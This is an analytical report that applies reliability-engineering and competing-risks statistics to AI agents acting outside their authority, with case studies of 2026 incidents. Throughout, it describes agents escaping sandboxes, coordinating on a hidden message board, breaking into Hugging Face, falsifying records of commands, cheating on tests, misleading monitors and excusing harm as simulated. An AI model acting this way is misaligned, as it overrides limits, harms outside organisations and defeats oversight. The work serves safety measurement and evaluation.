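Knowing what the tree should contain is harder for broader hazards, such as an agent escaping its developer's control. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. An AI system may also discover paths to failure that nobody had thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Real incidents, such as those of 2026, can serve as precursors and reveal some of the missing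 paths. Similarly, Sattison writes that an event that fits nowhere on a nuclear plant's trees is a sign that the risk model may be inadequate.

A barrier's failure rate also changes if the agent is looking for a way round it. Suppose that a command filter and a monitoring model each miss 1% of harmful commands in tests. If they fail independently, both miss 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that one harmful command in 100 comes from an agent that responds to a blocked command by trying other ways to complete its task, and that this agent gets past each barrier half the time. Its commands that get past both barriers would then be 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 in 10,000, of all harmful commands. They would account for about 96% of the failures, but a test that included only careless commands would not reveal them.

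Developers can test barriers against agents instructed to defeat them, and use the resulting failure rates in the tree. A more capable agent may defeat the barriers more often than those rates suggest. Barriers that the agent can't influence are easier to assess. A backup on a disconnected machine should fail equally often whether the deletion was careless or deliberate, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from ordinary drills, much as they do for a diesel generator.

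## Competing outcomes in the logs of AI agents

Suppose the company with the ungated databases installs a monitor that halts any run it flags as suspicious. Of the next 1,000 runs, 690 complete their tasks, the monitor halts 300, and 10 delete data that the company needed. Nobody knows how the 300 halted runs would have ended, so a manager who reported a harm rate of 1% and counted the other 990 runs as safe would be assuming that none of the 300 would have caused harm. Runs that end because the agent succeeds or asks for help are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because they don't show what the agent would have done on later attempts.

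### What the halted runs would have done

If the company switched off the monitor and the agents behaved the same way without it, the outcomes of the 10 harmful runs and the 690 completed runs would not change. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 halted runs might have ended in harm, so the harm rate without the monitor lies between 1% and 31%. A longer log doesn't narrow this range, since a million runs with the same proportions would still include 30% with unknown outcomes.

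Statisticians call such limits *Peterson's bounds*. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, states them generally. The share of units that would have failed by a given time is at least the share that visibly failed and at most the share that had ended for any reason. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, describe the bounds as "pointwise sharp", meaning that at any single time the data cannot rule out either limit. If the company planned to give its agents longer tasks, the runs that now finish would continue and might also fail, so the upper limit would be 100%.

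An analyst can narrow the range only by assuming something about the halted runs. If the monitor had picked 300 runs at random and halted them at the start, the other 700 would be a fair sample, and the harm rate would be 10/700, or 1.4%. If it had halted only runs that were about to delete something important, the rate would be 310/1,000, or 31%. Both cases would produce the same counts in the log: 690, 300 and 10.

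Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that any record of when individuals died and from which cause could have been produced by some set of independent causes, however closely the real causes are linked. A perfect fit to a model that assumes independence is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent. In Tsiatis's example with two linked causes, 45% of individuals would live to age 8 (in arbitrary units) if the first cause were the only one, but a calculation that assumes independence gives less than 2%.

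Assuming independence makes the risk look too high in that example, but probably too low for a monitor that halts suspicious runs. Lindqvist discusses a similar case in engineering, where a maintenance crew services a machine part before it fails. The crew usually knows something about the part's condition, so the parts it services are not a random sample.

Engineers sometimes assume instead that a part gives a warning before it fails, and that the crew's chance of noticing the warning doesn't depend on when the part would have failed. They can then correctly estimate how long parts last from the failures the crew missed, because every part eventually fails. Most agent runs would never end in harm, so the same assumption would be enough to estimate how far into a run the harm tends to occur, but not how many of the 300 halted runs were dangerous.

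Bounds can be informative even without such assumptions. *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* (Honoré and Lleras-Muney, 2006) examined why the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s. Deaths from heart disease had fallen dramatically over that period. If the two diseases share causes, many of the people saved from heart disease may have been especially likely to get cancer, which would hide progress against it. Honoré and Lleras-Muney obtained fairly tight bounds without assuming independence, and these suggested much larger improvements in cancer than earlier estimates had.

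The company can do better than the statisticians by continuing some of the halted runs. Suppose it picks 30 of the 300 at random and continues them in a sandbox that the agents treat like the real database, and 12 of them delete something important. It would then estimate the harm rate without the monitor as 1% + 30% × 12/30, or 13%, with a 95% range of roughly 8% to 18%.

### A model with several endings

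Bouke's competing-hazards model follows a run one attempt at a time. An attempt can end the run in three ways: the agent completes the task within its authority, stops safely by declaring the task infeasible or asking a person, or causes a *scope escape*, an effect outside what the operator authorised. A monitor that halts runs adds a fourth ending. Otherwise the run continues, including after a blocked attempt, in which a control prevents the agent from doing something out of scope.

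The hazard rate of escape is the product of two probabilities:

*e* = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt at this point in the run, and *b* is the chance that the environment lets such an attempt take effect. If an agent tries to delete a live table 2% of the time and the database permits 5% of those commands, *e* is 0.1%. Halving either probability halves the hazard rate. Developers mostly influence *a*, through training and instructions, while the company running the agent mostly influences *b*, through permissions and isolation.

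Let *s* be the chance of completion at each attempt, *g* the chance of a safe stop and *d* the chance that a monitor halts the run. The chance that the run ends at a given attempt is then *h* = *s* + *g* + *e* + *d*. To escape at attempt 7, a run must first get through six attempts without ending. The cumulative incidence of escape after *K* attempts adds up these possibilities. If the chances stay constant, it is

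(*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*K*</sup>]

In an example from Bouke, escape and completion are equally likely at each attempt, and the agent never stops safely. If each has a 1% chance per attempt, 9.2% of runs escape within ten attempts. If each has a 10% chance, 44.6% do. With unlimited attempts, half of the runs would escape in both cases. The figure is lower in the 1% case only because 82% of those runs are still going when the test ends. An evaluation that counted these unfinished runs as harmless failures would make the agent look much safer than it would be if allowed more attempts.

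Using a Kaplan–Meier curve and treating each completion as a censored observation would be a different mistake. With 10% chances, the curve would give an escape probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%, instead of 44.6%. The 65% figure applies to an imaginary agent that can never finish its task but is otherwise unchanged. The correct calculation, the *Aalen–Johansen estimator*, multiplies the share of runs still going at each attempt by the fraction of them that escape at that attempt, and adds up the results.

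### How many retries to allow

The same formula gives the largest number of attempts that keeps the probability of escape within a tolerance *ε*:

*K* = ln(1 − *εh*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*), rounded down

If *ε* is at least *e*/*h*, no limit is needed, because even unlimited attempts would stay within the tolerance.

Suppose the company accepts a 1% chance of escape per run. At each attempt, its agent has a 15% chance of completing a database update, a 0.9% chance of stopping to ask for help and a 0.1% chance of escaping. The long-run probability of escape is 0.1/16, or about 0.6%, so the company needs no retry limit. If a missing file makes the update impossible, the long-run probability rises to 0.1/1, or 10%, although the agent is no more likely to escape at any one attempt. To keep the risk below 1%, the company can then allow only ten attempts. With its present limit of 50, the probability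 of escape is about 4%.

The company could also train the agent to ask for help more readily. If the agent stopped safely on 9.9% of attempts instead of 0.9%, its long-run probability of escape would be 1% even on the impossible update, and the company would again need no limit. On an impossible task, escape is therefore certain in the long run only if the agent never stops on its own and nobody halts it.

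These limits depend on the chances staying constant. An agent that knows it has one attempt left may take a risk it would have avoided earlier, so changing the budget could change the hazard rate. Bouke therefore warns against applying estimates from one budget to another without evidence about how the agent responds to the budget.

Running several agents raises the probability that at least one escapes. The size of the increase depends on how similar their runs are. If 20 agents each have a 4% chance of escape and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 56%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 4% to 80%. Copies of one agent working on the same impossible update are unlikely to be independent.

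To estimate the hazard rates from logs, the company must decide in advance on the retry limit and on what counts as an attempt, such as one command or one turn. It must use the same unit throughout and record each ending separately. To separate *a* from *b*, it must either know *b* or record blocked attempts separately from successful ones.

### Blocked attempts as near misses

Blocked deletion commands are near misses that the company can collect in large numbers without damage. Suppose it replaces its agents' credentials with ones that cannot delete anything, so that *b* is close to zero, and logs every refused command. In 10,000 attempts, the agents send 200 deletion commands. The estimate of *a* is 2%, with a 95% range of about 1.7% to 2.3% if the attempts are independent. If the company had instead waited for escapes while its controls let through 5% of the commands, it would have seen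 about ten. Each could have destroyed data, and the estimate would have been much less precise.

A log of damage reflects both the agent's behaviour and the strength of the controls. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) separated the two by running agents under controls that either blocked or permitted unsafe actions. According to Bouke, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs, but those actions took effect in only 41%. In another evaluation that Bouke cites, 23 of 25 runs included a prohibited attempt, but only 3 had a prohibited effect. Anyone counting only effects would have concluded that the agent behaved well in most of those 25 runs.

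But *a* can vary with the agent's situation. Yu gave two models the same prompts and rules with and without tools, and they broke the rules in up to 85% of cases with tools but never without them. An agent's willingness to delete a table may also depend on whether deletion looks possible, so an estimate made with restricted credentials could be too low for an agent that can see it has full access.

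A refusal can also change what the agent does next. Some agents repeat the command, some try another way, and others give up. On an unprotected database, the first command would have succeeded. The company should therefore pay particular attention to the first blocked attempt in each run, because the agent has not yet been refused when it makes that attempt. If it has no other way to detect the controls, it can be expected to act up to that point as it would without them.

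In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) collected blocked attempts on a larger scale. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks under increasingly strict security settings. The strictest settings cut off most of the internet, made system files read-only and removed administrator privileges. The agents discovered these limits only when an action failed. The strictest settings blocked at least one action in 675 of 2,051 trials, about a third.

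The share of trials that included a blocked action depended strongly on whether the usual solution still worked. It was 14.4% on tasks where that solution worked, 51.6% where the restrictions broke it but left another one, and 67.8% where they made the task impossible. The agents rarely responded by stopping early. On the tasks that remained solvable, the strictest settings raised the share of runs that used up their time from 12.0% to 16.4%, but the share that failed early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. This is a crude measure of safe stopping, because Davidovich and colleagues identified early stops by how soon a failed run ended, not by whether the agent had asked for help.

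The number of blocked actions can be misleading. Trials that ran into the internet restrictions averaged 10.5 refusals, mostly because the agents kept trying, while trials that ran into the limits on privileges averaged 1.4. A blocked action also doesn't prove bad intent. It isn't alarming if an agent tries to download a package from a site it doesn't know is off limits. Agents often built the package from source instead, which broke no rule. The company should sort its blocked attempts by what would have happened if they had succeeded, as NRC analysts do with precursors, because one refused command to delete the backups is much more worrying than two hundred refused downloads.

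### When an agent loses sight of a rule

Agents on long tasks often have to summarise their earlier work, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the summary keeps the goal but leaves out the prohibitions. They ran five models a total of 1,800 times on simulated office and technical tasks, such as sorting email or restoring a faulty server. Every task could be completed using only permitted actions. They counted a loss of control only if an unauthorised action took effect, so blocked attempts didn't count.

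In 1,200 of the runs, three conditions varied independently: whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether the summary omitted the rules, and whether the environment offered a forbidden action that would work. When a forbidden action was available, 9.33% of runs with visible rules ended in loss of control, compared with 55% of runs with missing rules. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate in the runs with missing rules from 49.3% to 60.7%.

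No run lost control when forbidden actions were unavailable, whether or not the rules were missing. The definition of losing control guarantees this result, since an agent can't cause an unauthorised effect without an action that would produce one. Those 600 runs contain no exposure to escape, so they provide no information about *a*. Counting similar runs in a company's safety record would be the same mistake as counting reversible tool calls as exposure to irreversible harm.

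Ying and colleagues then ran the models under pressure on ten new kinds of task, with the rules missing and a forbidden action available. Loss of control occurred in 62% of 250 runs, from 30% for one model to 92% for another. When they repeated the runs with the rules restored, it never occurred. The forbidden actions would still have worked, so *b* was 1 throughout and only *a* changed. Shortening the text did no harm by itself. On four of the tasks, loss of control occurred in none of 100 runs with a summary that kept the rules, compared with 87% with a summary that left them out.

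This is strong evidence that missing rules caused the violations, but weaker evidence about how often agents break rules they know. In one task, the agent was supposed to prepare a rollback, which returns software to an earlier version, and wait for the release owner's approval. The summary omitted the need for approval, and the agents carried out the rollback in all 25 runs. An employee with the same summary might have done so too. The estimate of zero violations when the rules were visible is also imprecise. The 250 runs covered 50 combinations of model and task, each repeated five times. If the repetitions added no information, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be about 6%. In the earlier experiment, agents that could see the rules broke them in 28 of 300 runs.

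If an agent's logs come mostly from short runs in which the original instructions remain visible, they may therefore greatly understate *a* for runs long enough to need a summary. A database company could test this by inserting a summary that omits the rules into copies of ordinary runs. It would give the agent credentials that don't permit deletion and count the deletion commands the database refuses.

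### Giving the agent a way to stop

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes coding problems and changes their automated tests to contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions fails, so any program that passes has cheated, for example by editing the tests or by recognising them and returning the expected answers. The instructions tell the models to stop and report flawed tests, and not to modify them.

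GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks on the version built from real software bugs, with tests that contradicted one another. Zhong and colleagues then let models end a run immediately by submitting a phrase asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%, and the success rate on solvable versions of the tasks from 80% to 83%.

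The fall from 54% to 9% is what the competing-hazards model predicts if safe stops end many runs before the agent cheats. But the option might also have made GPT-5 less inclined to cheat. Bouke points out that the published rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because Zhong and colleagues did not report aborted runs as a separate outcome.

The timing of GPT-5's requests for help could indicate whether stopping alone explains the drop in cheating from 54% to 9%. Runs could last up to 50 turns, so if the chance of cheating was the same on each turn, a 54% rate implies a chance of about 1.5% per turn. For stopping alone to reduce the rate to 9%, GPT-5 would have had to ask for help on about 16% of turns, ending half of its runs within about four turns. Much later stops in the transcripts would suggest that the option to ask for help also changed how readily GPT-5 cheated, or that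 the chance of cheating was concentrated late in the run.

Zhong and colleagues also brought the cheating rate close to zero by hiding the tests, but this reduced honest performance. Hiding the tests mainly lowers *b*, because an agent can hardly tailor its program to tests it can't see. An abort option may be cheaper for a company than a stricter control, but it works only if someone honours the request. In one of the 2026 incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The agent's effective chance of a safe stop was therefore zero, even though it had a tendency to stop.

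### What the published records leave out

Bouke examined 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 to check whether published records contain enough information to estimate these probabilities. In 20 of the incidents, an agent caused an effect outside its authority. The other two were designed experiments whose effects stayed inside a sandbox. Six reports described tasks that the agent couldn't complete within its authority, and nine didn't make clear whether it could have. In 13 incidents the agent carried on instead of stopping, and five reports gave no information about stopping.

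Nineteen of the incidents involved internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. An estimate of *b* based on the incident reports would be too high, because people write them mostly about attempts that succeeded and rarely mention how many earlier attempts the controls had blocked.

We can compare possible and apparently impossible tasks in one incident report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had exchanged notes on an internal server, which OpenAI calls a message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

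If the agents discussed 100 tasks, 93 of them were among the 198 unsolved ones, which is 47%. The other seven were among the 700 solved ones, which is 1%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board. The number of tasks discussed cancels out:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

Rounding in the 93% alone means the ratio could be from about 44 to 51. The ratio also compares tasks rather than attempts. Agents that solve a task can stop working, while those that don't may continue until their budget runs out, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. Part of the ratio may therefore come from more time working rather than a higher hazard rate. Some of the unsolved tasks may also be solvable.

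Evaluations could record what incident reports lack, but most don't. Of the 102 that Bouke examined, 87 recorded either an out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's instructions. Only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 20 did both. Seventy-nine didn't distinguish runs that exhausted their budget from other failures. Only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 12 of those did so only partly. Ninety didn't state whether the agent knew its budget. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute.

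No evaluation reported every field needed to estimate the whole process. A study of reasoning effort came closest. It released all 840 of its runs and recorded blocked attempts and exhausted budgets separately, but it had no category for safe stopping.

Some of these counts depend on judgement. A second reading of the sources, which repeated part of the audit, agreed with the first on whether the incident tasks were feasible in only 55% of cases. Most of the disagreements were between an inferred answer in one reading and "unknown" in the other. For a sample of 30 evaluations, the two readings agreed on the unit of an attempt only half the time. Bouke also chose questions that suit his own model. But none of the evaluations that released step-by-step logs met all the conditions, even when he resolved every doubtful answer in their favour.

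The missing information would take little extra work to collect. Bouke proposes recording one row per attempt, with the attempt's number, the budget, whether the agent had that information, any out-of-scope action, whether that action took effect, and how the run ended, if it did. The database company could produce most of this from its existing command logs, but it would still have to decide which commands were out of scope.

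## Investigations of the 2026 AI security incidents

Investigators of the 2026 AI incidents reconstructed the events afterwards from security alerts and from transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions. They had no dataset with one row per attempt. Their findings are detailed enough for a rough precursor analysis of one intrusion, and also show how much an incident rate depends on which runs the investigators include.

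### The first signs at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not supposed to have internet access. They got software packages from an internal server that many agents shared, and this server became their main way out. OpenAI dates the first known misuse of the server to 20 April, when an agent wrote an arbitrary file to it.

On 8 May, during training, an agent's task depended on online documents it couldn't open. It tried to make the server fetch them, but failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it was missing. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the notes grew into the message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly because of information on the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

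An engineer using the NRC's method would now have set the server's probability of failure to 1 and asked what else stood in the way, which wasn't much. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated project, which reached the web by another route, found six Hugging Face user credentials that people had exposed publicly. They used these to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion. But precursor analysis also covers what would happen if separate faults coincided, as with the two broken generators. By the end of May, OpenAI's agents had found a way out, a way to tell one another about it, and working credentials for Hugging Face, though not all in the same project.

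Warning signs had also increased during training, but OpenAI measured them only after the incident. In one training run behind the main model involved, agents probed their surroundings out of bounds more often over time. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but more serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have shown nothing unusual.

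### An alert, an outage and a restart

On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

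To judge that advice, an analyst would have needed to estimate the chance that the agents would get out again and attack someone. This chance is easy to underestimate by considering one agent at a time instead of the whole test. If 20,000 agents search independently and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a new way out, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. A successful agent can then post the method on the board for the others.

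The agents' activity brought the server down late on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had created their own account on it and installed software that could run commands. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It had a rebuilt server running on 6 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it on 27 June. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

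In Bouke's terms, the repair lowered *b*, the chance that a forbidden attempt takes effect, but not *a*, the chance that an agent makes one. Many of the tasks were still impossible, and the main model had been trained while the earlier board and internet access existed. Even the new value of *b* was a guess, which OpenAI could have tested by running some agents on a copy of the rebuilt server with no internet connection. An agent reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

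### The intrusion and its detection

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents tricked Hugging Face's servers into revealing secrets and then ran their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrative access to several groups of machines. By the end of 13 July, they had run code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

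Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems, and on 20 July investigators connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the alert came eight days after it began. In an event tree, detection counts as a barrier only if it comes in time, so this alert would not count as one.

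OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but an alert helps only if someone acts on it. If a monitor catches 95% of such cases and staff stop the run in half of those, 52.5% of cases are still not stopped. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity after an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A drill could measure how reliably they do so.

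### What the outside investigators found

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

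When that 90% is used as a conditional probability for predicting the next incident, the 533 agents should count as closer to one observation than to 533. Most of them were copies of one model, and they were reading the same messages. If the board's main organisers had taken up a different project that day, perhaps none of the 533 agents would have attacked anyone.

The investigators also differ from OpenAI on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task within hours of setting up the board. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained an answer, which it didn't. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The difference affects what a developer should do next, because moving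 the answers somewhere safer would remove the agents' motive only if OpenAI's account is right.

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Its scope excluded the signs in May, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An analyst would most need answers to the last two questions to estimate a conditional catastrophe probability.

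The sample was also one-sided, because the roughly 1,300 transcripts came from searches for agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion. The tests had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined, and the data can't show what set those agents apart from the ones that did. About 6% joined if there were 20,000 agents, and about 2% if there were 60,000.

Some of the records were unreliable because agents had falsified them, a problem that engineers don't face when they assess diesel generators. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The investigators found only small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases.

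Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

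### Seven runs and four denominators

Anthropic's four incidents raise a different problem, which is how to estimate a rate from so few events. All four happened in security exercises from the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into other organisations' systems.

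Anthropic found the first three incidents, which consisted of six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. A later scan covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Its first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same six harmful runs and one more.

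The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident during a test that deliberately allowed internet access. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, which leaves one among the other models' 79 runs.

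| Runs included | Harmful or unsanctioned runs | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in the UK test | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's first scan | 6 | 141,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Wider scan, transcripts with signs of internet access | 7 | 9.2 million | 8 in 10 million |
| Wider scan, all transcripts | 7 | 481 million | 1.5 in 100 million |

The rate of harmful runs fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 between Anthropic's first scan and the whole of its wider one, although the number of harmful runs went up. The rate fell because the wider scan added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which this kind of incident could hardly have happened, not because Claude had become safer. The wider scan was a good way to look for missed cases, but its total number of transcripts is a poor measure of exposure.

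The relevant exposure is the number of runs in which Claude had an offensive task, an open internet connection and no easy way to finish inside the exercise. The count of 141,000 transcripts comes closer to this, but it probably includes many runs in which Claude solved the task or never found the connection. The 21% comes from runs that all had internet access, but it covers only one challenge, and even for that challenge the 95% range is about 10% to 36%.

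The numerator also depends on what counts as an event. Opus 4.7's four runs were repetitions of one exercise, and the model made the same mistake about the same company in each, so it may be fairer to count four events than seven. A lower severity threshold would raise the count, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting round a restriction on data that required a fee. The NRC avoids this difficulty by setting a minimum conditional probability for an event to count as a precursor.

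In the UK test, an agent tried to get the maintainer of a software project to accept its code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The maintainer, who stopped the attempt, had no part in the test. The test can't show how often maintainers accept such code, which an analyst would want to know.

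### The incident that the first scan missed

Anthropic's first scan missed the January incident with Opus 4.6 because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. A wider scan then detected all four known incidents and found nothing else as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is limited evidence that the scan would find others. A scan with a 47% chance of catching each incident, independently of the rest, would have a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the scan, which may have made them easier to find than unknown incidents.

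A model that reviews transcripts can also repeat the mistake of the model it is reviewing. When Anthropic tested another of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. An event tree that treated the agent's restraint and the monitor as independent barriers would have missed that one false assumption could disable both.

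### Resampling from a real transcript

Investigators can approximately rerun an incident involving an AI agent, which historians can't do with an event like the Cuban missile crisis. In *resampling*, they give the model a real transcript up to a chosen point and have it continue from there many times. The share of continuations that end in harm is an estimate of the probability of harm from that point.

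Resampling can show how easily a near miss could have gone further. Anthropic's research model was attacking another organisation's systems when it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic resampled from that moment and allowed up to ten more actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of continuations, so whatever stopped it was less reliable than the log alone suggests.

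Anthropic doesn't know how long the attack would have continued after those ten actions. If the model had another 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if a continuation that ignored the warning once kept ignoring it, the attack could have gone on until the run ended.

Investigators can also edit the transcript before resampling to learn which safeguards would have helped. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real to the transcript, just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of continuations, as it had without the edit. A blunt statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from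 using that route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A reminder of which systems were in scope worked well only when it was recent. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of continuations if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 engaged the target system in about 69% of continuations without a notice on the system forbidding access, and in 23% with one. Figures like these can be used as branch probabilities in an event tree, where a reminder given three turns earlier would have a 60% probability of failure.

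When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every continuation within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The competing-hazards model would predict this result when the chance of a safe stop is high.

Resampling is biased because each continuation inherits everything the model has already done. A model that has taken a thousand actions in an attack may continue partly to stay consistent with them. In the longer continuations, another Claude model also had to make up the outside systems' replies, and it may have got them wrong. Resampling also doesn't measure how often a run reaches the chosen point. If one run in 10,000 got that far and 94.5% of those continued, the chance of a run doing both would be about 0.9 in 10,000, but resampling provides only the 94.5%.

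### Starting again in a simulation

To study whole runs, Anthropic built simulated versions of the misconfigured exercise in which the only solution was out of scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

The 82% rate is about 20,000 times the rate in the first scan. This could be because conditions like those in the simulation arose in only about one in 20,000 of the scanned runs, or because the simulation makes Claude behave much worse than it really would. Anthropic could find out by counting the real runs that met the conditions. Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 22% of simulated runs and attacked the real company in four real runs. If the simulation is accurate, about 18 real runs should have met the conditions. If the count were 1,000,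 the simulation would be exaggerating the risk more than fiftyfold.

Anthropic is unsure how far the results generalise. An automated auditor ran the simulations and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates of such behaviour are probably higher than in a fixed exercise. Anthropic also doesn't know how often an impossible task or an unclear authorisation arises in ordinary use. The models were right that the environment was fake, perhaps because messages supposedly from people read like a language model's work. But Mythos 5 also excused its behaviour by claiming the environment was fake when it was on the real internet, so the results can't be dismissed on that ground.

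In about one in 4,000 of its training episodes, Mythos 5 had already justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that the website or application was only simulated. Anthropic could have counted these precursors before releasing the model, but it began looking for them only after the incidents.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a model it had trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The published error range for that figure, roughly 26% to 52%, is consistent with about 50 runs. If the other models also had 50 runs each, any of them could have a true attack rate of nearly 6% and still have shown no attacks.

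METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. The reports it has since published on Anthropic deal with other questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. In November, METR (2026) judged the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The 33% measured for Mythos 5.1 may therefore already be out of date.

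### How close to something worse?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, wrote afterwards that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She based this on the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their projects were and how far they went to deceive the scoring program. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company. She thought they might then compromise the monitoring and draw in newer models.

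The blogger thezvi (2026) was similarly alarmed in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, and criticised OpenAI for saying so little about its own decisions. This matters for a precursor analysis because the decision to let the run continue on 27 June was a barrier that failed, and nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how often that barrier would fail again.

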